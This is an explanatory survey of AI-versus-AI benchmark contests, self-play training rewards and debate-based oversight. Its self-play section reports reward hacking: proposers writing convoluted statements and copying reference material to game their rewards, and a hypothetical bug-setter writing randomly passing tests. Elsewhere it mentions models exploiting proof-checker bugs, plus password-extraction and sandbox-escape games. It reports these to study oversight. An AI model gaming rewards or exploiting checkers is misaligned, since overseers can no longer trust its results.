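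Solvers also have an incentive to claim that a question is ill-posed. If the judges agree, the organisers drop the question and every result that depends on it. A solver that can answer should benefit from keeping the question, but one that can't will lose anyway, so it risks nothing by alleging a fault. Every other model in the pool can also challenge the proposer's own answer, and a single upheld objection removes the question. If each of seven critics had a 2% chance of getting a sound question thrown out, the question would have a 13% chance of being lost.

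The Token Games gives solvers even more for a faulty question, a full point, but they can't influence whether a question is ruled faulty because the checker decides before they see it. MathDuels has no formal complaint process either. Its verifier model examines a problem whenever at least one solver's answer differs from the proposer's. The verifier reads the solvers' reasoning, so a solver's argument that a problem is ambiguous could still influence the decision.

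### Competitive but not zero-sum

A duel in The Token Games is zero-sum, because only the difference in points matters.

MathDuels is competitive but not zero-sum. A model's overall rating is the average of its solver and proposer ratings. Failing Kimi K2.5's subset problem lowers a model's solver rating, but the cap may prevent Kimi K2.5 from gaining anything. When the verifier model removes an ill-posed problem, the solvers that failed it benefit and its proposer loses nothing.

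A proposer that set an easy problem and a solver that failed it would then both benefit if the problem were removed, at the expense of the solvers that got it right. The same is true in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, where a round has a winner and a loser unless the question is dropped.

### What happens when models train on such rewards

These contests only measure models, whereas in self-play training one model or a pair sets problems, solves them and learns from the results. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, so it can show what behaviour an incentive produces over thousands of rounds.

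Training rewards differ from a contest's in how they treat problems the solver never solves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve programming tasks. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and it is penalised for an invalid task. In The Token Games, a valid puzzle that defeats the opponent always earns the full point. A problem that nobody can solve may be a fair test, but it gives the solver nothing to learn from.

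Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used a similar reward for a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. The scale is as follows:

- A bug that fails the automatic validity checks earns −1.
- A valid bug that every repair attempt fixes, or that none does, earns −0.8.
- Any other bug earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that fix it.

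The model makes eight attempts at each bug. The bug-setter earns 0.775 if only one attempt succeeds but loses 0.8 if none do, so aiming for the hardest possible bug is a mistake. Wei and colleagues calculate that the best target is a success rate of around 20%. This game isn't zero-sum either, because the bug-setter and the solver both lose when no attempt succeeds.

Wei and colleagues argue that games in which one player sets bugs for another to solve differ fundamentally from chess or Go, where long self-play can be expected to produce stronger players. A sufficiently capable bug-setter could earn the maximum score without teaching the solver anything. It might write a test that passes at random one time in five, whatever the solver does, or keep to one narrow skill, such as long multiplication, and add digits as the solver improves. These arguments are theoretical, and they note that a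 model unaware of its situation might never find the strategies. They did observe a milder problem when the instructions were simple, as the bugs shrank to superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a model on about 3,300 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. For each unsolved statement, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one for the solver to practise on. In one version of the experiment, the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, and was highest for problems that were hard but still solvable.

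That proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These statements met the reward's definition of difficulty and gave the solver more usable practice problems, but the extra practice didn't help it with the original statements.

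The remedy was a third model, called the Guide, which scored each problem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the projected share of statements that the solver would eventually prove was 67.1%, against 65.5% without it. That gain is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points of uncertainty that Bailey and colleagues attach to such projections. The Guide had a much larger effect on the problems themselves, which stayed close to the originals in length and form. Lean could check every proof but not whether a statement was worth proving, so the system still relied on the Guide as a judge. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their faults.

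Other training methods support the same conclusion. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes formal verification, in which a program proves that code meets its specification, as a reward that models cannot exploit, but good results also depended on varied problems of suitable difficulty. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer earns more for tasks that change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. When the proposer could see the material behind those problems, it learned to copy that material, until the designers added a factor for novelty.

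Designers of training methods must also decide how to handle bad problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives no reward for an invalid problem and a limited reward for a valid one with incorrect code, much like the cap in MathDuels. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the decision to admit a task from the reward for its difficulty. The Token Games combines the two by using the same check of the sample solution to exclude bad puzzles and penalise their proposers one point.

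The strongest proposers in The Token Games favour certain subjects, though none of this proves that contests already suffer from the same problems. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse. After the duels, Henniger and Poesia used three models to measure the puzzles' difficulty. These models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about the digits of a number. The scoring rule gives a proposer no reason to change subject once it has found one its opponents handle badly.

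## Who settles a dispute when no program can check the answer?

MathDuels, the mathematics contest that Xu and colleagues built, includes a problem posed by Gemini 3.1 Pro that fewer than half of the models solved. It asks how many different groups, a kind of algebraic structure, have exactly 2,024 elements and meet a condition on some of those elements. The answer is 15. In The Token Games, a program could check a proposed answer by feeding it into the puzzle, but this problem allows no such check. Anyone who doubts the answer has to redo the mathematics or trust someone who has.

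MathDuels and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking both include problems whose answers no program can check, and both still use a judge for a narrow task. MathDuels uses a verifier model when answers disagree. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking also accepts written proofs, and its judges rule on alleged errors instead of marking whole answers.

### A verifier for disagreements

Xu and colleagues entered 19 models, and each wrote 30 problems spread evenly over six areas of mathematics. A proposer works in three stages:

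1. It receives an area of mathematics and writes instructions for composing a hard problem in it.
2. It follows its own instructions and produces a problem with an answer, which must be a single mathematical expression.
3. It rewrites the problem to make it harder, sometimes more than once.

Xu and colleagues tested what the stages contribute by having the four strongest proposers also write problems with some stages left out. Solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when the proposer wrote them in a single step, 9.5% when it wrote its own instructions first, and 25% when it also rewrote them. Letting the solvers run code lowered the last figure only to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty comes from reasoning, not long calculations.

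Every other model then attempts each problem. A program compares each solver's final answer with the proposer's and recognises different ways of writing the same number, such as 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 1 and 1,793. If all the answers match, there is no further check. If at least one differs, GPT-5.4 acts as the verifier. It receives the problem, the proposer's answer and each distinct answer from the solvers, along with their reasoning, and decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, which answer is right. That answer is then used for scoring, as 98 was for Kimi K2.5's subset problem.

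The verifier also replaced DeepSeek-V3.2's answer to its own problem in the same way. The problem asked for the largest factor by which integration can enlarge a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose total integral is zero. The problem was sound, but DeepSeek's answer was wrong. Fifteen of the 17 models that Xu and colleagues count as solvers gave 1/π, and the verifier adopted that answer.

In the published formula for this step, the verifier chooses only among the solvers' answers, so it would have no way to uphold a proposer whose correct answer no solver found. The formula may just be incomplete, since the verifier does see the proposer's answer.

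### How much the verifier catches

After the verifier excluded 11 problems, the solvers made 10,062 attempts at the 559 valid ones. About 39% of those problems were solved by every solver, so they don't separate the models.

Solvers did worst in discrete mathematics, with 82.5% of answers correct, and best in probability and statistics, with 92.2%. Xu and colleagues think this reflects the kind of problem that models write in each area more than the areas themselves. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that requires a lot of specialist theory but is nearly routine for a solver that recognises the method, and 17 of 19 models are listed as solving it. Only 11 of 19 solved another of its problems, which was to count the ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided figure under a few simple rules. That problem needs no advanced knowledge, but the solver has to find a way to organise the count.

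The verifier only examines disagreements, so it cannot catch an error shared by the proposer and all the solvers. If they all make the same mistake, or read an ambiguous question the same way, the problem counts as valid and easy.

Xu and colleagues tested the verifier, GPT-5.4, by repeating its work on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models made the same decision about exclusion on 97.5% of them. Exclusions are rare, so this high agreement is weak evidence that the verifier is reliable. If all 11 excluded problems were among the 414, a second verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97.3%. The paper does not report how many problems both models excluded, which would be a more useful figure.

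The evidence on choosing answers is better. When both models kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They differed on two problems, and a manual check found that each model was wrong once. When each model made two more attempts and used its most common answer, both mistakes disappeared. A single ruling by a strong model is therefore usually right, and repeating it a few times is an easy way to guard against mistakes.

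GPT-5.4, the judge, is also one of the 19 contestants and the best solver among them, so it rules on disputes about its own problems and answers. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro offers some protection against favouritism, although Gemini is a contestant too.

Xu and colleagues argue that a contest like this gets harder whenever a stronger model joins. The two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, wrote the stronger problems. Among the other 17 models, the three most accurate solvers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5. The two newest models defeated at least one of those three with 27.6% of their problems, compared with 8.0% for the other 17.

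The stated sample of 275 newcomer problems does not fit a contest in which each model wrote 30, though 16 out of 58 would give the same percentage. The comparison also slightly favours the newcomers, because the three earlier leaders wrote some of the other problems and did not have to solve their own. Neither point comes close to explaining the threefold gap. But the result covers only two entrants, both exceptionally good at setting problems. A new model that solved problems well but wrote poor ones would not have the same effect.

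### Witnesses and critiques

Answers in MathDuels are relatively easy to verify because each is a single expression. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a question may require a proof several pages long, and two correct proofs may have little in common. Marro and colleagues expect that people who can no longer assess such proofs as a whole will still be able to judge something smaller.

A witness is a short piece of evidence that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample, an algebra mistake in a particular line, a test that a program fails, or two statements that contradict each other. A judge must be able to check it by reading only the relevant excerpt of the answer.

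For example, one dispute in the contest arose from a question about compact self-adjoint operators, which extend symmetric matrices to infinitely many dimensions. The solver described measuring an operator's size by squaring its eigenvalues (the numbers by which it stretches certain directions), adding the squares and taking the square root, and called this the trace norm. It is actually the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The trace norm of such an operator is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. An operator whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4 has a Hilbert–Schmidt norm of 5 and a trace norm of 7. A judge who knows the two definitions can see the mistake without checking the rest of the answer.

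A critique is a claim that something is wrong, together with concrete evidence for it. Marro and colleagues allow three kinds of claim: that the answer contains an error, that the question is ill-posed, or that the answer is too obscure to check because it skips important steps or leaves symbols undefined. An upheld claim of obscurity counts against the solver just as an error does, so a solver can't protect a weak proof by making it unreadable.

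An answer is critique-resilient if no critic working within a fixed budget of effort produces a valid claim that it is wrong or unclear. The contest treats such answers as correct. There is no answer key, and the proposer's own answer has no special authority.

### From question to verdict

Marro and colleagues entered eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and gave each of them 44 topics in mathematics. A question passes through these steps:

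1. The gate. The proposer writes a question and its own full answer. Every other model may attack either, and a single upheld claim removes the question.
2. The answer. Each of the other seven models answers the question. A model that gives no answer loses the round.
3. The critique. The proposer reads the solver's answer and either accepts it or alleges a fault. If it accepts, the solver wins.
4. The debate. The two models argue about the alleged fault for up to five turns each, and either can concede.
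5. The vote. The six models outside the round rule on the claim. They can find, for example, that the fault is real, that it does not exist, that it is trivial, or that the answer is wrong for some other reason.
6. The appeal. If the six do not all return the same finding, a person decides.

The results were as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions (8 models × 44 topics) | 352 |
| Questions that passed the gate | 271 |
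| Question–answer pairs (352 × 7 solvers) | 2,464 |
| Pairs on questions that passed the gate | 1,897 |
| Solver gave no answer | 78 |
| Proposer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| Proposer challenged the answer | 618 |
| Judge models all upheld the challenge | 566 |
| Judge models all rejected the challenge | 10 |
| Challenge went to a person | 44 |

The last three figures add up to 620, two more than the published number of challenges. With either total, the judge models settled about 93% of the challenges without human help.

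The judges could not settle the trace-norm dispute. The solver conceded the mistake during the debate, and five of the six judges upheld the critique with full confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo noted the concession but ruled for the solver, treating it as a successful defence, although under the instructions a concession confirms the critic's claim. Requiring unanimity is useful here because one confused judge can only cause a delay. It gives no protection when all six judges make the same mistake, because no person reviews a unanimous ruling.

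The human rulings took about 90 hours in all. The people who made them had master's or doctoral degrees in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including AI models, and could skip questions outside their competence. A second person reviewed uncertain rulings, and a third broke ties. The main contest needed 61 rulings: 44 on solvers' answers, 16 on proposers' own answers and one on an ill-posed question. Another 125 rulings came from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts to write valid questions.

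If the 90 hours cover all 186 rulings, each took about half an hour on average, which is long for a claim that is supposed to be easy to check. This still saved a lot of time. At the same pace, people would have needed roughly 900 hours to rule on all 1,819 answers, and a whole answer should take longer than a single claim.

### Could weaker judges do the same work?

Nobody can yet test how people would judge models far beyond human ability, so Marro and colleagues use weak models as substitutes for human judges. If GPT-3.5 Turbo can rule sensibly on disputes between much stronger models, people may be able to judge models stronger than themselves.

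When each of the eight models took the place of the human adjudicators, all of them, even GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, consistently agreed with the human rulings. The ranking of solvers stayed the same with three of the models as final judge. With each of the other five, only two adjacent solvers swapped places.

The stable rankings are weak evidence. People directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so replacing those decisions could hardly have changed the order of eight models whose abilities differed widely. High agreement was also easy to reach, because only about 4% of the challenges failed. A judge that accepted every challenge without checking it would have been right about 96% of the time.

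Marro and colleagues also compared models' answers with their critiques, treating the judgments of the stronger GPT-5.4 as correct. GPT-5.4 marked only 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers correct but agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. Across all eight models, it agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques but marked anywhere from 16% to 99% of each model's answers correct. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

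However, the published scores suggest that this test checked only whether the errors critics alleged were real. Each agreement rate is published with an F1 score, which combines the share of alleged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the critic found. For every model, the two numbers are consistent only if the critic found all the real errors. No critic is that good, so the test probably left out the errors that critics missed. If so, it shows that weak models seldom make false accusations, but not how many real errors they find.

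### Is one alleged error easier to check than a whole answer?

The idea behind Critique-Resilient Benchmarking comes from research on AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.

A judge may be able to settle a dispute that is too large to check in full by narrowing it to something small enough to check. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The judge asks each model for the total of each half and checks that the two totals add up to that model's answer. If they do for both models, the models must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half in dispute and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the models disagree about a single number,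 which the judge can look up.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended this kind of reasoning by designing debates in which an honest model needs only a feasible amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the transcript. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

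These theorems apply to idealised judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question with a definite yes or no. Marro and colleagues likewise require that their judges never uphold a false claim. Real judges sometimes uphold false claims, and real debaters may fail to find the step where an argument goes wrong. The theory makes it plausible that checking can take little work, but experiments are needed to show whether today's models benefit.

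Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They chose fairly weak models as checkers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and gave them research-level proofs that people had already marked as valid or invalid. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole proofs, it had a 68% chance of rating a random invalid proof as more suspect than a random valid one, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it had a 90% chance of rating a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one. The two figures describe different sets of items, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap is wide and in the direction Marro and colleagues predict.

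Nie and colleagues built OSVerify to exploit this gap. One part of the system looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. Another part checks every proposed error 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if any error is confirmed enough times. With the threshold set to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones. The same model rejected 35.9% when it voted 16 times on each whole proof. Training the checking part further raised OSVerify's rate to 62.3%.

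The narrower task helps a great deal, but about four in ten invalid proofs still get through. A bad proof can survive because nobody proposes the real error or because the checker dismisses it. On a different set of competition-style problems, finding errors was the bottleneck. The checker already confirmed about all the real errors the search found, and training it further brought no improvement. Marro and colleagues' argument is about checking, but their contest depends just as much on critics finding the errors.

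A checker that examines a single alleged error can also confirm an error that isn't there. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, the untrained version of OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b could not reject any invalid solutions without also rejecting at least one valid one. The checker must have confirmed at least one false accusation as consistently as it confirmed any true one. After training, the system could reject 85.8% of the invalid solutions without rejecting any valid ones.

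### When a critic helps a judge

A good critique helps only if the judge examines it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Automatic tests determined which answers were correct. In some trials the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer, and in others also from a critic.

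The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once a critic took part. Elasky and colleagues found signs of independent checking in 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20b's correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one, as the judge began to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

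Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result casts doubt on the agreement rates in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. A weak judge that repeats whatever the critic says would look reliable in a contest where 96% of challenges are justified, but would do badly if critics began making false claims.

Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking allows each side five turns, many of which may be unnecessary. In the trace-norm dispute, the debate mainly produced the concession that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo.

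Debate is less dependable when the judge cannot check the disputed claim for itself, as it could with a simple sum. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used factual claims about little-known technologies, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, which a judge cannot confirm from two opposing speeches alone. They gave about half of the human judges a mistaken view of the topic beforehand. Among all the people who read a debate, whether or not they had been misled, accuracy on the debated claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges without an implanted opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

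Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and in panels of identical models they gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion helped panels of seven judges that included different models. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking largely avoids the problem of judges giving in to one another, because its judges vote without consulting each other and come from several companies.

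### Errors without a short witness

Some errors are hard to show in a single excerpt. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, lists ways a proof can fail even though each section looks plausible. A definition may change slightly between sections, a case may be missing, or one section may rely on a result whose assumptions do not hold there. For example, page 3 may prove something for even numbers and page 40 may apply it to all numbers. Each page may look correct on its own, so a critic has to cite both to show the error. A judge can then check it quickly, but the critic has to keep the whole argument in view to notice it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after a false statement can still be logically valid. A critic that checks only whether each step follows from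 the one before will therefore miss the false statement.

A critic has even less to attack when the answer is only a number. If a solver answers 16 to the question about groups with 2,024 elements, the critic has no faulty step to point to. The critic would have to supply a correct count, and the judge would have to check all of it. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking avoids this problem by requiring complete, rigorous answers. MathDuels does not, and its verifier has to work out which of several numbers is right with only the solvers' reasoning to help.

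Judges may also disagree about what counts as an error. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had models check research proofs one step at a time, which located subtle errors that an overall verdict missed. Most of the remaining disagreements with experts arose because the checker demanded justification for something that specialists take for granted. A claim of obscurity in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking can lead to the same dispute, since the amount of detail a proof needs depends on its reader.

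Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work for matters of taste and struggles with claims that something exists when the answer gives no example of it. They tested it only on mathematics and warn against extending it to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

In mathematics, a program can still check the answer if the solver writes its proof in Lean, whose checker accepts or rejects every step. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so Marro and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they object that people have to trust the AI that wrote a formal proof if it is too long for them to inspect. People do have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) recommends that mathematicians publish formal versions of proofs obtained from AI, but notes that they can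 introduce subtle mistakes when they translate the definitions. It adds that models have found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get defective proofs accepted.

### What an answer proves by surviving

A witness that judges correctly uphold shows a real fault in the answer, but an answer with no witness against it may still contain a fault that its critics missed. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, every other model can critique the proposer's own answer, but only the proposer critiques a solver's answer. GPT-4o, one of the weakest models in the pool, wrote 37 of the 271 questions that passed the gate and was the only model checking the solvers' answers to those 37.

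A solver can win with an answer that the judges know is wrong. Suppose the critic alleges that a proof is circular, and the judges find that it is not circular but omits a case. Under the rules, they must reject the claim, so the solver wins the round. This limits the judges to ruling on the critic's claim, but it also means they must ignore an error they have noticed.

Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions among surviving answers to estimate how many wrong ones survive. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found 160 pairs, or 4.2%, in which the two could not both be right. Most of these involved weaker models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one of the answers, between 14.5% and 18.3% of pairs were contradictory, depending on the other model. Among the four strongest models, the rate was never above 0.4%.

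They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. They may be right, but the method misses any error two models share, because their answers agree. Strong models that learned from similar material could share mistakes and still almost never contradict each other. MathDuels misses shared errors too, since identical wrong answers never reach its verifier.

A 2026 paper presented a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers missed a mistake in an earlier version, and so did two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found it, according to Nie and colleagues. Under the critique-resilience standard, that version would have counted as correct for 12 rounds and failed in the next.

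A failed answer can also be mostly right. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints that each presented a solution to a major mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after correction. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking could have scored all 11 as losses. Similarly, the solver in the trace-norm dispute could lose even though the critic called the first two of its answer's three parts essentially correct. MathDuels, by contrast, gives full credit for a correct final expression however poor the reasoning behind it.

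Marro and colleagues consider it an advantage that surviving answers are accepted only provisionally. An ordinary test needs new questions when models outgrow it, but their existing questions can be reused with stronger critics, and the rankings will change if old answers are refuted. However, judges would have to rule on the new critics' allegations in each rerun, and the errors still undiscovered by then are likely to be the ones that take longest to check.

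## What do contests in board games, code and computer security measure?

A short program can apply the rules of chess, which determine which moves are legal and when a game is over, so chess needs no verifier model. The same is true of poker and of two programs fighting in a simulated arena. These contests remove the judge more fully than MathDuels or Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, but their results are harder to interpret. A model that wins at Liar's Dice has shown some skill at that game, but most people who read a benchmark want to know about other abilities.

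### The seven games of ZeroSumEval

*ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes software for pitting models against each other in seven games. A second paper with the same main title (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 7,000 games among 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama.

| Game | What the players do | What decides the result |
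|---|---|---|
| Chess | Play ordinary chess, writing moves as text | Rules of chess |
| Poker | Play a simple form of Texas Hold 'Em | Chips |
| Liar's Dice | Roll five dice each and bid on them until one player calls a bluff | Dice |
| MathQuiz | A teacher sets a maths question and a student answers it | Match with a target number |
| PyJail | A defender hides a secret in a restricted Python program and an attacker tries to get it out | Whether the attacker gets the secret |
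| Gandalf | A sentinel guards a password in conversation and an infiltrator tries to extract it | Whether the password comes out before the turns run out |
| Debate | Two models argue for and against a position | Marks from a jury of models |

Only debate needs an external judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score both sides against a numerical rubric, and the side with the higher total wins. GPT-4o was also one of the 13 contestants.

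In MathQuiz and PyJail one model sets a challenge for the other, so the software has to reject impossible challenges. MathQuiz does this by fixing the answer before the question exists:

1. A program called the manager picks a random whole number up to 1,000 and asks the teacher for a question with that answer.
2. The manager removes the number from the teacher's view and asks the teacher to answer its own question.
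3. If the teacher's answer differs from the number, the student wins. Otherwise the question goes to the student.
4. The student wins by giving the number, and the teacher wins if the student fails.

In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and of 5 when divided by 7. It then found the answer, 439, a second time without being shown it, but the largest Llama model failed in several attempts.

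This procedure is weaker than the one in The Token Games because the manager checks only that the teacher's answer matches the target, not that the target is correct. Suppose the target is 91 and the teacher asks for the largest prime below 92. A teacher that wrongly believes 91 is prime will give that answer both times, and the question passes. A student that correctly answers 89 then loses. A Python function that tested for primes would have rejected 91.

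The models of early 2025 were poor at setting challenges. In MathQuiz, students answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games. In PyJail, models broke out of their own sandboxes less than 2% of the time, although many of the sandboxes looked complex and well protected. A defender that fails this test loses, so attackers won nearly every game without attacking anything. PyJail results are therefore almost no evidence of how well a model can break out of another model's sandbox.

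GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best combined rating over the seven games, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, came last. Khan and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families that were told to think step by step. The ordinary models generally did better, which is the opposite of what maths tests would suggest, and the paper doesn't explain why. In Gandalf, the few models that had any success at extracting passwords were mostly reasoning models, but so were most of the models that gave their own passwords away. A combined rating hides this pattern because it averages the two results.

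### Losing by an illegal move

In a ZeroSumEval chess game, a DeepSeek model used a knight to attack a Llama model's king and rook at once. Llama then lost, but only because it could not produce a legal reply. The ratings treat such a win like a checkmate. Some models in the tournament played legally for 50 moves, while others stopped producing legal moves after the tenth.

How often such wins occur depends heavily on how many attempts the organiser allows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing a legal move on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the model must make 40 moves in a game.

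| Attempts allowed per move | Chance of forfeiting the game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

In practice, attempts are not independent, since a model that has lost track of a bishop will probably propose the same illegal bishop move again. Even so, the retry rule can raise a model's results from hopeless to respectable without any improvement in its chess.

ZeroSumEval gives a model five attempts at a legal chess move and feedback on its mistakes. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules on the public site of the same name, where models play one another. A chess player there gets four attempts, with no list of legal moves and no reason for a rejection, and loses the game if all four fail. In the site's poker games, a second illegal action in a row counts as a check or a fold, so the model loses at most one hand. In its version of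 Werewolf, the model only misses a turn. A model that often writes malformed moves will therefore look worse at chess than at the other two games, for reasons that have little to do with its skill at chess.

### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025. The announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, cites the subjectivity of human judges as a reason to use games.

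Each pair of models played 40 chess games, 20 with each colour. The ratings for models available in February 2026 are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Model | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
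| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |

The organisers set the lowest-rated model's score to zero, so these ratings are not comparable with those of human players. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the positions and found that the models were roughly level in the early moves, but the gap between them widened in the middle of the game. This suggests that the ratings reflect more than memorised openings.

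Luck is a bigger problem in poker. Game Arena reduces it by dealing every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped the second time. If the first player wins 60 chips with a pair of aces and the second player wins only 40 with the same aces, the first player is 20 chips ahead, and the effect of the cards has largely cancelled out. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, in batches of 100. After every hand, both players see each other's cards so that they can learn how the opponent plays. The instructions tell the models to maximise their expected winnings, because the organisers worried that a model might otherwise play cautiously to protect its chips, or play to entertain.

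Werewolf has eight players, two of them secretly werewolves. The players talk, then vote to eliminate someone they suspect. A program counts the votes, so there is no external judge, but each vote is still one model's opinion of what the others have said. The game rewards persuading models, which may be a different skill from persuading people. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both Werewolf and chess in February 2026, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). In March, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed the newly added Claude Opus 4.6 second in two-player poker and GPT-5.4 second in Four in a Row.

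By November 2026 Game Arena had a combined leaderboard of ten games, which Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe:

- chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which both players see the whole board;
- poker, Dark Hex and Bargaining, in which each player has hidden information;
- Word Association and the Coin Game, in which teams of two copies of the same model play each other.

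Every game has equal weight, so a game with many matches doesn't dominate the ranking. But half the total weight goes to games with an open board, so a model that excels at those will do well overall. Mathematicians have worked out perfect play for two of them, Four in a Row (a forced win for the first player) and checkers (a draw), so a conventional program could play either without error. A model's rating in these two games measures how well it can work out its moves without such a program.

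The organisers asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game tests six abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. The raters skipped games they didn't know, so each game received between three and 15 ratings. Their agreement was fairly good, at about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A program decides who wins, but the claim that the winner is good at planning depends on these researchers' opinions of the game.

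### Programs that fight for their authors

In CodeClash (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), each model writes a program to play in its place and improves the program between rounds. The benchmark has six arenas, including BattleSnake (survival on a grid), RoboCode (tank combat) and Core War, where two programs share a computer's memory and try to shut each other down.

A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models have up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then the two programs compete. Each model receives the logs of the competition but has no access to its opponent's code, and nothing carries over from earlier rounds except what the model has written into its own files. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680.

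| Model | Overall rating | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
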